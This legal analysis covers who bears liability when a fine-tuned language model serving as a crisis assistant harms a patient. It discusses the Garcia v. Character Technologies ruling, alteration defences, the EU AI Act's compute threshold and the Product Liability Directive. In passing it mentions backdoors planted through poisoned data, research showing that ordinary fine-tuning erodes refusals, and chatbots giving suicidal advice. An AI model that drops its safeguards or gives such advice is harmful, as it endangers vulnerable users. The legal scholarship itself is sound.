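A general-purpose model resembles raw material because it has many uses and the customer gives it its final character. Unlike sand, though, a model is designed by its developer, who chooses the training text, decides which requests the model should refuse, tests it and sets the terms of release. The model can also hold a conversation before any customer changes it. A better comparison, from the comments to section 5, is a truck chassis or multi-functional machine, which works on its own but which buyers can build into many different products. On that view, a patient could challenge the model's design, which the raw-material comparison would rule out.

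The simplest defect would be something in the model that the developer never intended, such as a hidden malicious behaviour planted through poisoned training data, much like arsenic in coffee beans. The patient would need to show that the model departed from its intended design and that the departure survived fine-tuning and caused the dangerous advice, but not that a better design existed.

A design claim is harder, because every language model sometimes makes mistakes. Where courts require a reasonable alternative design, the patient would need evidence of a practical change that would have prevented the injury. Such evidence could resemble the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding a small quantity of documents about well-behaved AI to the original training text made a model choose misaligned actions much less often in test scenarios. But their model was small and the scenarios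 did not involve patients, so an expert would have to show that a comparable change works on the commercial model without making it much less useful.

The court would also have to decide which tasks the model must perform safely. Suppose the original model gives dangerous advice in 20% of simulated crisis conversations. That would be strong evidence against the model if its developer had advertised it for health care. It would be weaker evidence if the developer had sold the model for writing software and clearly warned about medical use, because a component does not have to suit every purpose a buyer might choose.

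The harder case is a model that behaves well when it leaves the developer but badly after ordinary fine-tuning. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, harmless training data often had this effect. The developer would say that its component was sound, like the Komatsu press with a working light curtain. The patient could answer that developers sell these models for fine-tuning, so a safeguard that routine fine-tuning removes was never adequate for the intended use. Some models in the experiment lost much less of their safety training than others, which suggests that sturdier designs may be possible but doesn't prove that the developer could have built one at reasonable cost.

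The patient's argument seems right for common, harmless training data but weak for unusual or plainly dangerous data. New Mexico's model jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, gives the argument some support. It extends product liability to material meant for further processing if that material is substantially unchanged in the finished product, or is in a condition in which the supplier could reasonably have expected others to use it. The extent to which further training shifts responsibility to the fine-tuner is a separate question.

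Poor warnings can also make a component defective. A Florida Bar article on section 5 explains that the supplier of a sound component generally has no duty to warn about the dangers of the end product. But a model's tendency to stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning is arguably a danger of the model itself. The developer can disclose it once to all customers without studying their products, so the usual objection that gathering the information is too burdensome is weak here.

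Product liability law has a malfunction doctrine that lets a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that would not ordinarily happen without one. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar doctrine in negligence law for foundation models. The patient would not have to find the faulty step in a training process that only the developer can examine. When several firms contributed to the product, however, the patient would still need evidence that the malfunction began in the developer's model and not in the fine-tuner's work.

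### Botero Arcila's factors

Mozilla's Mark Surman asked, in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, who should be liable in a case almost identical to the patient's. Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, has tried to answer such questions using the law of raw materials and components. In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), she identifies five factors for courts to consider. The table applies them to the patient's case.

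| Factor | Facts that point to the developer | Facts that point to the fine-tuner or clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Relative expertise | It knew how fine-tuning affects its model, and the fine-tuner was a novice | The fine-tuner had specialists in both AI and crisis care |
| Stage at which safety measures are most efficient | One change to the original model would have protected every customer | A few hundred test conversations before sale would have revealed the problem |
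| Context of deployment | It promoted the model to health-care firms | The clinic gave the assistant to patients in crisis without supervision |
| Foreseeability of specific uses and risks | The licence named mental-health care as the purpose | The licence prohibited medical use, and the fine-tuner hid its plans |
| Participation in the outcome that caused the harm | Its staff chose the training data or designed the crisis procedure | It had no contact with the fine-tuner after supplying the model |

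The factors are easy to apply when they agree. If a novice fine-tuner built the assistant with the developer's engineers, under a licence for mental-health care, all five may support holding the developer liable. If a well-staffed company downloaded the weights and concealed a prohibited use, most of the factors weigh against doing so.

The factors give less guidance in the more likely case where a developer licenses its model for mental-health care and offers only standard support, and the fine-tuner skips an inexpensive test. Foreseeability supports holding the developer liable, while efficiency and participation support holding the fine-tuner liable. The list doesn't rank the factors or assign percentages, so two judges could apply it carefully and reach different results.

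The list would also change the law if courts treated each factor as a possible ground for liability. Under section 5, the furnace maker in *Kellar* was not liable even though it knew the customer's plan, and superior expertise alone has not made suppliers of sound parts liable. The factors fit existing law better if courts use them to interpret its open terms. Expertise is relevant to the sophisticated-buyer defence, the intended setting is relevant to whether the model is defective, and participation is already the second route to liability.

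Botero Arcila's report for the Mozilla Foundation addresses the division of liability more directly. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes her as saying that an accident may result from several mistakes by different firms, and that opaque systems make these mistakes hard to find. According to Mozilla, she recommends choosing the type of liability first, then deciding how firms should share it, and finally dealing with their unequal access to information. Under her basic rule, each firm would share responsibility if the claimant can show that it was at fault. Courts would ease or reverse the burden of proof and give claimants better access to evidence, and stricter liability would apply in some cases.

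The report focuses on European law, but its concern about evidence applies equally in America. The test in Section 5 is whether the model was defective when it left the developer, yet the developer and fine-tuner hold most of the records that could show this. A patient with a good claim may lose only because neither firm has to explain its part. Easing the burden of proof would help, but it could also make a firm pay for a failure that began elsewhere if its records cannot prove that.

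### Google and Character.AI

The main American ruling on the liability of a language model's supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, which made the Character A.I. app, over her son's death. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway refused to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier.

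Garcia's complaint tied Google to the app in several ways:

- The founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. Google refused to release LaMDA publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, and its employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.
- The founders allegedly began working on their start-up while still at Google. Garcia alleged, "on information and belief", that the model behind the app was invented and first built there. That phrase means the plaintiff believed the allegation but lacked first-hand knowledge.
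- In 2023 Google agreed to supply cloud services, including the specialised chips that ran the start-up's model, and received a note convertible into shares.
- In August 2024, after the boy's death, Google obtained a licence to the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

Conway rejected one version of the argument. A company does not become a supplier when someone else copies its published work, so Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that the start-up had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. The judge compared this to an earlier case in which a plaintiff argued that the makers of a brand-name drug had supplied a "component" because a generic manufacturer copied their label.

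This part of the ruling should reassure researchers who publish papers about model designs, since a fine-tuner that reads a paper builds its own model. A developer that publishes weights gets less protection, because fine-tuners put the developer's actual model into their products. The developer could still argue that giving weights away is not the kind of commercial distribution that section 5 covers, a question that did not arise in *Garcia*.

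The claim survived because Garcia alleged more than copying. She stated in her complaint that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the start-up had developed the app "on Google's architecture". On substantial participation, Conway relied on the allegation that Google's cloud services and chips were necessary to build and run the product. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the car maker Saturn, which was not enough. Garcia also alleged that integrating the language model had made the app defective because the model's human-like manner led her son to read too much into its words.

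The reasoning about cloud services is the weakest part. Almost every AI product needs chips and servers, but supplying them is not the same as helping to design the product. Under the comments to section 5, providing technical services is also not enough by itself. If a supplier could be liable just because its service was necessary, every cloud company would be exposed to claims over its customers' apps. Conway did not go that far, since she considered the services together with the alleged transfer of Google's technology, but she did not explain how much weight she gave each allegation.

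Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. She accepted that Google's internal research on LaMDA could support an inference that it knew the start-up was distributing a defective product. In 2023 the Supreme Court had held that Twitter did not aid terrorists who used its ordinary public service, but Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to the start-up's needs. A developer that customises a model for a client it knows to be selling a dangerous product could face the same claim, even if the model itself is not defective.

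On negligence, Conway held that the defendants owed a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She discussed the defendants together and did not examine what Google could have controlled. This requirement would matter more to a developer that releases downloadable weights, because it usually cannot alter or recall a customer's copy.

On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible legal claim, so none of these rulings established that Google had done what Garcia alleged. Google denied that any of its proprietary parts were in the app. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove what the founders took from Google, what Google's engineers did for the start-up and how the model's design contributed to the death.

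Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, concludes that AI suppliers should make sure that their component stays safe after integration and that the system receiving it is safe. This may be prudent, but it goes beyond the order. Section 5 exists largely to spare suppliers from checking other companies' products, and Conway let the claim proceed because Google had allegedly participated. Sayidali is more persuasive about exclusive partnerships and joint design, which involve the supplier in ways that a plaintiff can use.

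The case settled before a jury heard the evidence. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. The settlement left liability undecided and gave no appeals court an opportunity to review Conway's reasoning.

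No later American decision appears to have settled when the supplier of a language model is liable for another company's product. Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive but do not have to follow it. A developer that only sells access on standard terms could distinguish it easily, because Garcia alleged a much closer relationship.

The question has become more urgent for anyone with a new claim over the Character A.I. app. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). It plans to keep operating while it looks for a buyer. If it cannot pay its claimants in full, they will have a strong reason to sue Google too. They would then have to prove Google's involvement, which Garcia only had to allege.

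## When modification moves responsibility to the fine-tuner

If the patient gets past the component-supplier rule by showing that the developer's model was itself defective, the developer can still argue that the fine-tuner's later change to the model caused the injury. American courts know this defence well, mostly from cases about factory machines whose owners removed a safety guard.

### Altered products in American law

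The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the older summary on which most states built strict product liability, makes a seller liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". A change counts if it creates or increases the danger that injures someone. States disagree about whether a change counts if the seller could have foreseen it.

New York law strongly protects sellers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine because it could not make strings of beads with the gate intact. The machine crushed a young worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if the alteration was foreseeable. The same court later recognised two situations in which a manufacturer may still be liable. One is where it deliberately built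 the product to work without the safety feature, as with a forklift that had a removable overhead guard (*Lopez v. Precision Papers*, 1986). The other is where it failed to warn customers about the danger of an alteration it should have expected (*Liriano v. Hobart*, 1998, about a meat grinder without its guard).

Other states make foreseeability central. Arizona's statute gives the seller a defence only if the alteration was not reasonably foreseeable. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), cite an Ohio decision holding that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. Under North Carolina's statute, the seller instead loses the defence if it expressly consented to the change or if the change followed its instructions. Where the defence fails, the plaintiff must still prove a defect, often by showing that a practical design would have resisted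 the alteration.

A developer can also argue superseding cause, in negligence as well as product liability. A later act by someone else is a superseding cause if it falls so far outside the risk the defendant created that the law no longer holds the defendant responsible, even though the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Foreseeable carelessness by a later party rarely qualifies. Deliberate crimes qualify more often, but the Restatement makes an exception where the defendant's conduct was negligent because the crime was likely. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, compares this with *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

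### Three ways to lose a safeguard

Suppose first that the fine-tuner downloads the weights and deliberately removes the model's refusals because they interrupt patients' conversations. In New York, this is close to the bead maker's hole in the gate, and the developer has a strong defense to a design claim. In Arizona, the developer would struggle to argue that the change was unforeseeable, since anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can make it. The patient would then need to identify a better design. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but Ramakrishnan reports that they have not yet succeeded. If no such safeguard exists, the developer's only safer choice was to keep the weights private, so the patient's complaint is about the decision to release them. Superseding cause also depends on that decision, because the fine-tuner's deliberate act probably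 relieves the developer of liability unless the risk of that act is what made the release careless.

The developer's position is weaker if the fine-tuner trains on harmless transcripts and never notices that the refusals have weakened. The fine-tuner has used the model as the developer meant customers to use it, and researchers have warned of this side effect since 2023. Under Arizona law, the change was foreseeable. In New York, the patient could compare the model to the forklift, or claim that the developer failed to warn. The fine-tuner's failure to test is ordinary carelessness, which seldom supersedes an earlier wrong. A specific warning with a recommended test would protect the developer best. If the fine-tuner ignored both, a jury could reasonably assign it most or all of the blame.

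Both defences are weakest when the fine-tuning runs on the developer's own service. The alteration defence concerns changes made after a product leaves the seller's control, and here the weights never leave. In North Carolina, the developer has arguably consented to the change by selling the service. The patient can also point to the developer's continuing failure to inspect the training or withdraw the altered model. However, negligence law requires only reasonable care, and Ramakrishnan notes that some organisations may lack the capacity to monitor such a service. If a fine-tuner disguised harmful examples to get past a competent screen, the developer would have a good argument that the deception was a superseding cause.

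These results give developers an incentive to give up control of their models, because a firm that keeps control also keeps more of the liability. The difficulty of proving which model was used strengthens this incentive. In Ramakrishnan's example, a criminal uses an open model in a cyberattack and the victims cannot show which model it was, whereas a hosted service could have logged the use. The developer therefore faces less risk of liability if it chooses the more dangerous form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury can treat that choice itself as careless.

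### Careless release, storage and entrustment

Product liability generally covers only products that a business sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan argues that it almost certainly does not cover a developer that posts weights for free with no commercial motive, but may cover one that gives them away for commercial advantage. Negligence applies to conduct that creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm, even if no one sold or distributed anything commercially.

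In his example of open release, a teenager downloads a model from a public repository and it induces the teenager to self-harm. The developer had not adequately tested for that tendency, so it may be liable even though it earned nothing from the download. Poor security can also be negligent, for instance if an employee steals the weights of a dangerous model and uses them to kill people. In a third example, a developer considers its model too dangerous for the public but gives a copy to an outside tester, where an insider steals and misuses it. Reasonable checks would have revealed that the tester was compromised, so the developer is at fault for trusting it, even though the model itself may be sound.

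This last argument could apply to developers who carelessly license models to fine-tuners, but Ramakrishnan limits it. He describes a university that obtains a model's weights and fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this negligently and a patient is misdiagnosed, it may be liable. He argues that the developer should not be liable unless it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. By the same reasoning, a developer could license its model to an established health-care company without supervising the training. It would be more exposed to liability if it supplied a start-up that had already released an untested crisis assistant.

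Some people in the industry would go further and exempt base model developers entirely. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that liability should attach only to specific applications of a technology. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible but accepts that courts may need to narrow the developer's duty, as they have done elsewhere. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences. A similar ruling could spare developers from vetting every fine-tuner while leaving them liable when they ignore clear warning signs.

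Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, makes a more basic objection. Negligence depends on which precaution the defendant should have taken, so it offers little when no known precaution would have prevented a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That principle supports Ramakrishnan, but it would not cover an open model that helps most of its users and endangers a few. A plaintiff suing over such a model would need a more flexible test that weighs risks against benefits.

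Ramakrishnan also identifies gaps that negligence law leaves:

- It rarely compensates purely financial or emotional harm. A child whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversation may suffer severe distress and have no claim. He would have courts extend the duty of care to cases where the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.
- Proving carelessness is expensive, and the people with the necessary expertise often have ties to the leading developers.
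- Liability can discourage developers from investigating risks, because their findings may become evidence that they knew of the danger and may lead to punitive damages.
- No damages rule can fully deter a harm that would cost more than the developer owns.

The third gap directly affects fine-tuning because a developer that measures how quickly its model loses its refusals creates evidence that the alteration was foreseeable. If it never runs the experiment, it can try to plead ignorance, although published research makes that harder. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

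### The case for protecting open release

Open weights have benefits that their developer cannot charge for. Researchers who study how models work internally usually need the weights, and outside safety researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission. Open release may also keep a few large companies from controlling the technology. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, say that openness lets start-ups and researchers take part in development and oversight, but warn that it can also entrench large technology companies and save foreign adversaries years of work. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued in comments to a US government agency that broad regulation based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values.

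Strict liability would threaten these benefits, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes while receiving only part of the value. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that can find security flaws. Once many such models exist, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. A jury can consider this when deciding whether the release was negligent, but it would not matter under strict liability.

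None of this justifies immunity for open-source developers. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) that liability should not depend on openness. He traces the idea that these developers deserve special treatment back to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. Giving something away does not excuse carelessness. His argument is especially strong when a large company gives away weights to attract customers to its other products.

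Hobbyists have a better claim to protection. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who puts a defective free model into a public app. If courts extended product liability to free releases, the hobbyist could be liable along with the developer, since the doctrine applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. Applying negligence to both would be fairer, because a jury would expect far less testing from the hobbyist.

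Nobel and colleagues also reject a simple division between open and closed models. This matters for the alteration defence because a developer may publish its weights but withhold the training data and test results that a fine-tuner needs to anticipate problems. That developer has given up control of the model without giving the fine-tuner the means to use it safely, so a court should be slower to accept that responsibility passed to the fine-tuner.

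### Fine-tuning as a change in capability

Leyi Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that liability rules wrongly treat fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. In her account it is "capability reconfiguration", because it changes what the model will do, how risky it is and which settings it suits. She proposes a liability framework with five elements:

1. Responsibility follows a firm's ability to control the model.
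2. The duty of care continues through the whole life of the fine-tuning and adjusts as it proceeds.
3. Liability for training data is a separate matter with its own rules.
4. An objective standard determines whether an expansion of the model's capabilities was foreseeable.
5. Firms must disclose risks and keep records.

The framework addresses four patterns of risk. Fine-tuning can compound a model's existing biases, and new capabilities can spill over into areas the fine-tuner did not intend. The altered model can also be poorly suited to the setting where it is deployed, and responsibility can fragment among the firms involved. Zhang finds that the European Union has begun to move toward her approach, and that China's rules on generative AI provide a basis for that approach but no specific way to attribute liability.

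The proposal works best when the fine-tuner holds the weights and removes safeguards on purpose, because the party in control is then also the one at fault. It is harder to apply when the damage is accidental. The objective standard would stop a fine-tuner from escaping liability because it had never heard of the problem, which seems right for a firm selling to clinics. But the fine-tuner has limited control over the result if the original model's safeguards were fragile. On a hosted service both firms have control, and the first element does not determine how much responsibility each should bear. The fifth element may be the most useful to the patient, since no court can tell which firm controlled what without records from both.

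### The AI Act's compute threshold

The EU AI Act regulates models but does not itself provide compensation for injured people. Most of its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", normally the developer. Providers must document their models and share information with the firms that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

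The Act's articles do not state clearly when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. Its preamble says only that a modifier's duties should be limited to the modification, for example to adding information about new training data. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, therefore proposed a computing threshold. As Hacker and Holweg describe it, a modifier would become a provider if it used at least a third of the computing used to train the original model. It could also become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its work first brought the combined total to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission kept the one-third figure as an indicative test in its July 2025 guidelines.

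Few fine-tuners come anywhere near it. Take Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). For a given model, the computing that training requires is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. A third of the original computing therefore corresponds to about 5 trillion tokens. Yet in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, 1,600 general instruction examples were enough to weaken this model's refusals sharply. If each example had 500 tokens and the training went through the set three times, the total would be:

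1,600 × 500 × 3 = 2.4 million tokens

The fine-tuner would have to do about two million times as much training to reach the threshold. Assuming longer or shorter examples would change that figure but not the conclusion.

The threshold is also a poor guide to whether a modification gives a model dangerous new abilities. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and many were equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase. Other changes, such as new instructions or a document database, may involve no training, so they cannot count towards the threshold. By contrast, a company that used a lot of computing to teach a model another language could become a provider without making the model more dangerous.

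The rule has a sensible administrative purpose. A firm can estimate how much computing power it will use before it starts, and thousands of small businesses avoid duties that they may be unable to perform. Williams and colleagues report that the AI Office expected very few modifiers to come within the rules. But if courts borrowed the threshold to decide who is responsible for an injury, they would almost always overlook the fine-tuner, even one that had deliberately removed every safeguard.

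### Adding a check on consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the computing threshold and add a second test. Before releasing a modified model, the firm would carry out "consequence scanning", a structured review of whom the change could affect and how. The method comes from an engineering practice that ranks possible failures by how severe, likely and detectable they are. If the review revealed a major new risk, the firm would become a provider regardless of how much computing it had used. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not normally make the firm a provider, but training it on hate speech would.

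Hacker and Holweg give an example very close to the patient's case. A firm trains a chatbot on human ratings of its answers, but the training leaves out psychological warning signs, and the chatbot sometimes gives suicidal advice. They would typically treat the firm as a new provider. They would also treat it as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, which has its own rules on modification.

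The second test catches deliberate removal of safeguards and training on obviously risky data. It is less reliable for accidental damage, which reading the training data would not reveal. Hacker and Holweg considered requiring thorough evaluation after every fine-tune, which would catch more of these cases, but thought the burden too heavy for smaller firms. They recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models as good practice, but not as the trigger for provider status. A short before-and-after test of refusals and relevant medical questions would be a reasonable compromise.

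Hacker and Holweg's liability rule relies on comparing the modified model with the original. If the original model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier is liable. If it does, the developer is liable, and if both contributed, each may be liable for the whole loss. To allow this comparison, Hacker and Holweg propose a store where developers could voluntarily deposit their original models. Legislators could create a presumption of fault or a defect against a developer that had not deposited its model. The developer could rebut the presumption with other evidence, which it could show to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement.

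This would help a patient who has no access to the original model, but the rule favors the developer too much in two situations. The first is when a model's safeguards fail under routine fine-tuning. Because the original model passes the test, the fine-tuner bears the whole loss even if a more robust design was available. The second is when the fine-tuning happens on the developer's own service. Hacker and Holweg say in a footnote that their examples assume the developer has no remaining control over the modified model and gave its users adequate instructions. The first assumption is usually false on a hosted service.

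### Whether to regulate fine-tuners directly

European and British policymakers could also place duties on fine-tuners by statute. Williams and colleagues would support this only if a modification has raised risk to an unacceptable level, or is sufficiently likely to do so, and if duties on the fine-tuner would meaningfully reduce that risk. The second condition might not be met for a fine-tuner working through an API, because it may be unable to find or repair a fault in weights it cannot see.

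The alternative is to make developers guard against harmful modification, for instance by restricting what customers can change. This involves far fewer firms, but it cannot prevent every harmful change and may lead developers to refuse useful ones. Williams and colleagues expect that some duties on developers will be necessary. For now, they recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and fine-tuners, and they want policymakers to be ready to regulate particular fine-tuners later. Their caution is understandable, because they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm. This may be partly because it is hard to prove that a modification was responsible, a difficulty the patient also faces. They also discuss clearer tort rules, which would help fine-tuners know which tests a court is likely to expect without bringing thousands of small firms under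 a regulator.

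## The European Union rule that makes manufacturers liable together

If the clinic and its patient were in Europe, the patient's best claim would probably be under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own legislation. This one replaces a 1985 directive. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took reasonable care. When several manufacturers are liable, an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of them.

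The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first come into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, so products launched on that day fell under neither the old law nor the new one until a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules (Article 21), which could split the patient's case between the two laws. If the fine-tuner launches its assistant in 2027 using a model from 2025, the developer could argue that its component falls under the old law, which did not mention software.

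### Which products and harms the Directive covers

Under Article 4(1), software is a product. According to the preamble, this is true whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. A model alone is not a complete system, but it can be a component, which Article 4(4) defines to include any intangible item that a firm builds into a product.

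The American dispute over expression could arise here in a narrower form, because the preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The developer might argue that its model supplied only words. This argument seems weak, because an e-book's content is set before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot's advice is generated when the software runs. According to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution".

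Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.

The patient could therefore claim medical costs and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Psychological harm counts if a doctor certifies it, it affects the patient's general health and it could require treatment, so a few distressing conversations would not be enough. The Directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or financial loss without any of the listed damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for injuries, but not for money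 that the agent loses.

### The manufacturer and its component supplier

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7). Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users, which sets a high standard for an assistant meant for people in crisis. According to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the fine-tuner could not avoid liability by telling patients that the assistant makes mistakes.

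Under Article 8(1), the fine-tuner is liable as the assistant's manufacturer. Its liability covers defects in the developer's model, because it chose to build that model into its product. The developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective.

This resembles the first route to liability under the American component-supplier rule. The Directive has no equivalent of the second route, which covers suppliers that participate substantially in integrating a sound component. If the developer's engineers designed the assistant's crisis procedure around a sound model, the patient would have to sue under national fault law or argue that the developer jointly developed the assistant and was therefore one of its manufacturers under Article 4(10).

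Under Article 11(1)(f), the developer, as the component's maker, escapes liability if it proves that the assistant's defect is attributable to the assistant's design or to the fine-tuner's instructions. This defence fits a developer that ran a fine-tuning job exactly as its customer specified. Unlike the New Jersey court in *Zaza*, the EU legislators made no exception for obviously dangerous specifications. A developer that knowingly trained a model on replies encouraging self-harm might therefore still be able to use the defence, and the patient would then need a negligence claim.

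The defence is harder to apply to a model that loses its safeguards during routine fine-tuning. The developer would blame the fine-tuner's design, and the patient could reply, as in an American court, that the model was unfit for a use it was sold for. Under the EU rule, the developer has to prove the defence, which favours the patient.

The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Article 11(1)(e) allows this defence, though some member states exclude it. Courts must consider the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the developer knew. Given the published research on how fine-tuning affects refusals, the defence is unlikely to succeed when the defect is a loss of safeguards.

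When a developer is based outside the EU, as many are, Article 8(1)(c) also makes the importer and the developer's authorised representative liable. If neither is based in the EU, liability passes to a "fulfilment service provider". That term is defined as a firm that warehouses, packs and dispatches goods, so it will rarely apply when customers download a model or reach it through an API.

### The fine-tuner as a modifier

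This section has so far treated the assistant as a new product that contains the developer's model. A court could instead treat it as a modified version of the developer's product. Under Article 8(2), the fine-tuner would then count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the model outside the original manufacturer's control and afterwards supplied it or put it into service.

The choice matters because a modifier has a defence that an ordinary manufacturer lacks. Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is simple to apply to a machine with a new motor and old brakes. But fine-tuning may change every weight in a model, so on a literal reading every part is affected. A more sensible approach would be to compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. If both versions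 gave the same dangerous advice in 20% of test conversations, the fine-tuner could argue that its work did not affect that defect. If the fine-tuner were instead treated as the manufacturer of a new product, it would not have this defence, because it would be liable for the developer's component too.

A firm that sells a mental-health assistant under its own name looks more like the manufacturer of a new product than the modifier of an existing one. The rules for modifiers more naturally fit a firm that publishes an altered version of a model for others to use.

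#### What counts as substantial

Article 4(18) refers first to product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

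The first condition could have a perverse result. If a developer studies how fine-tuning weakens its model and records the risk in its assessment, it has foreseen the change. The modification may then not count as substantial, and the fine-tuner may avoid becoming a manufacturer by this route. A developer that never studied the risk could more easily argue that the change was unforeseen.

Hacker and Holweg argue that the relevant safety law is the AI Act, so a firm that becomes a provider under that Act automatically becomes a manufacturer under the Directive. Using one definition for both laws would be simpler, but it would extend any weakness in the AI Act's test to compensation law, including a computing threshold that almost no fine-tuner meets. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026)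 by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

#### Modifications that the developer permits

A second difficulty comes from the words "outside the manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. The manufacturer also has control while it can supply updates. Fine-tuning on the developer's own service is clearly within the developer's control, so Article 8(2) does not make the fine-tuner a manufacturer. The fine-tuner may still be one because it developed the assistant or put its name on it.

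The developer loses an important defence. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market (Article 11(1)(c)). Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control.

It is less clear whether a developer has authorised changes to downloaded weights. Many open-weight licences expressly allow fine-tuning, which, read literally, is authorisation, so the developer would remain exposed to liability for changes it never saw. The developer could cite a passage in the preamble under which a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But that passage does not mention modification,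 and expressly permitting a change goes further than failing to prohibit it. A court might reasonably distinguish a general licence to modify from approval of a particular modification. Unless it does, European developers cannot count on reducing their liability by giving up practical control of their models, as American developers sometimes can.

A substantial modification also restarts the time limit for claims when the modified version becomes available. An injured person normally loses the right to claim ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a physical or psychological injury was slow to appear. The preamble applies the restart to software updates and to AI systems that continue to learn.

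### Free and open-source models

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Posting software on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial supply. If the fine-tuner builds its assistant on a model that volunteers released in this way, the fine-tuner, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that model.

Software can fall outside the exemption even if it is free, because Article 4(7) covers products that a business supplies free of charge. Under the preamble, software is also commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services would struggle to show that it acted outside a commercial activity.

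Some open-weight models may not qualify as free and open-source software in the first place. The preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. A licence that prohibits medical use does not give everyone those freedoms. A developer that includes this prohibition could therefore lose the exemption, even though the prohibition helps it argue that it did not foresee the clinic's use.

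### Evidence and presumptions

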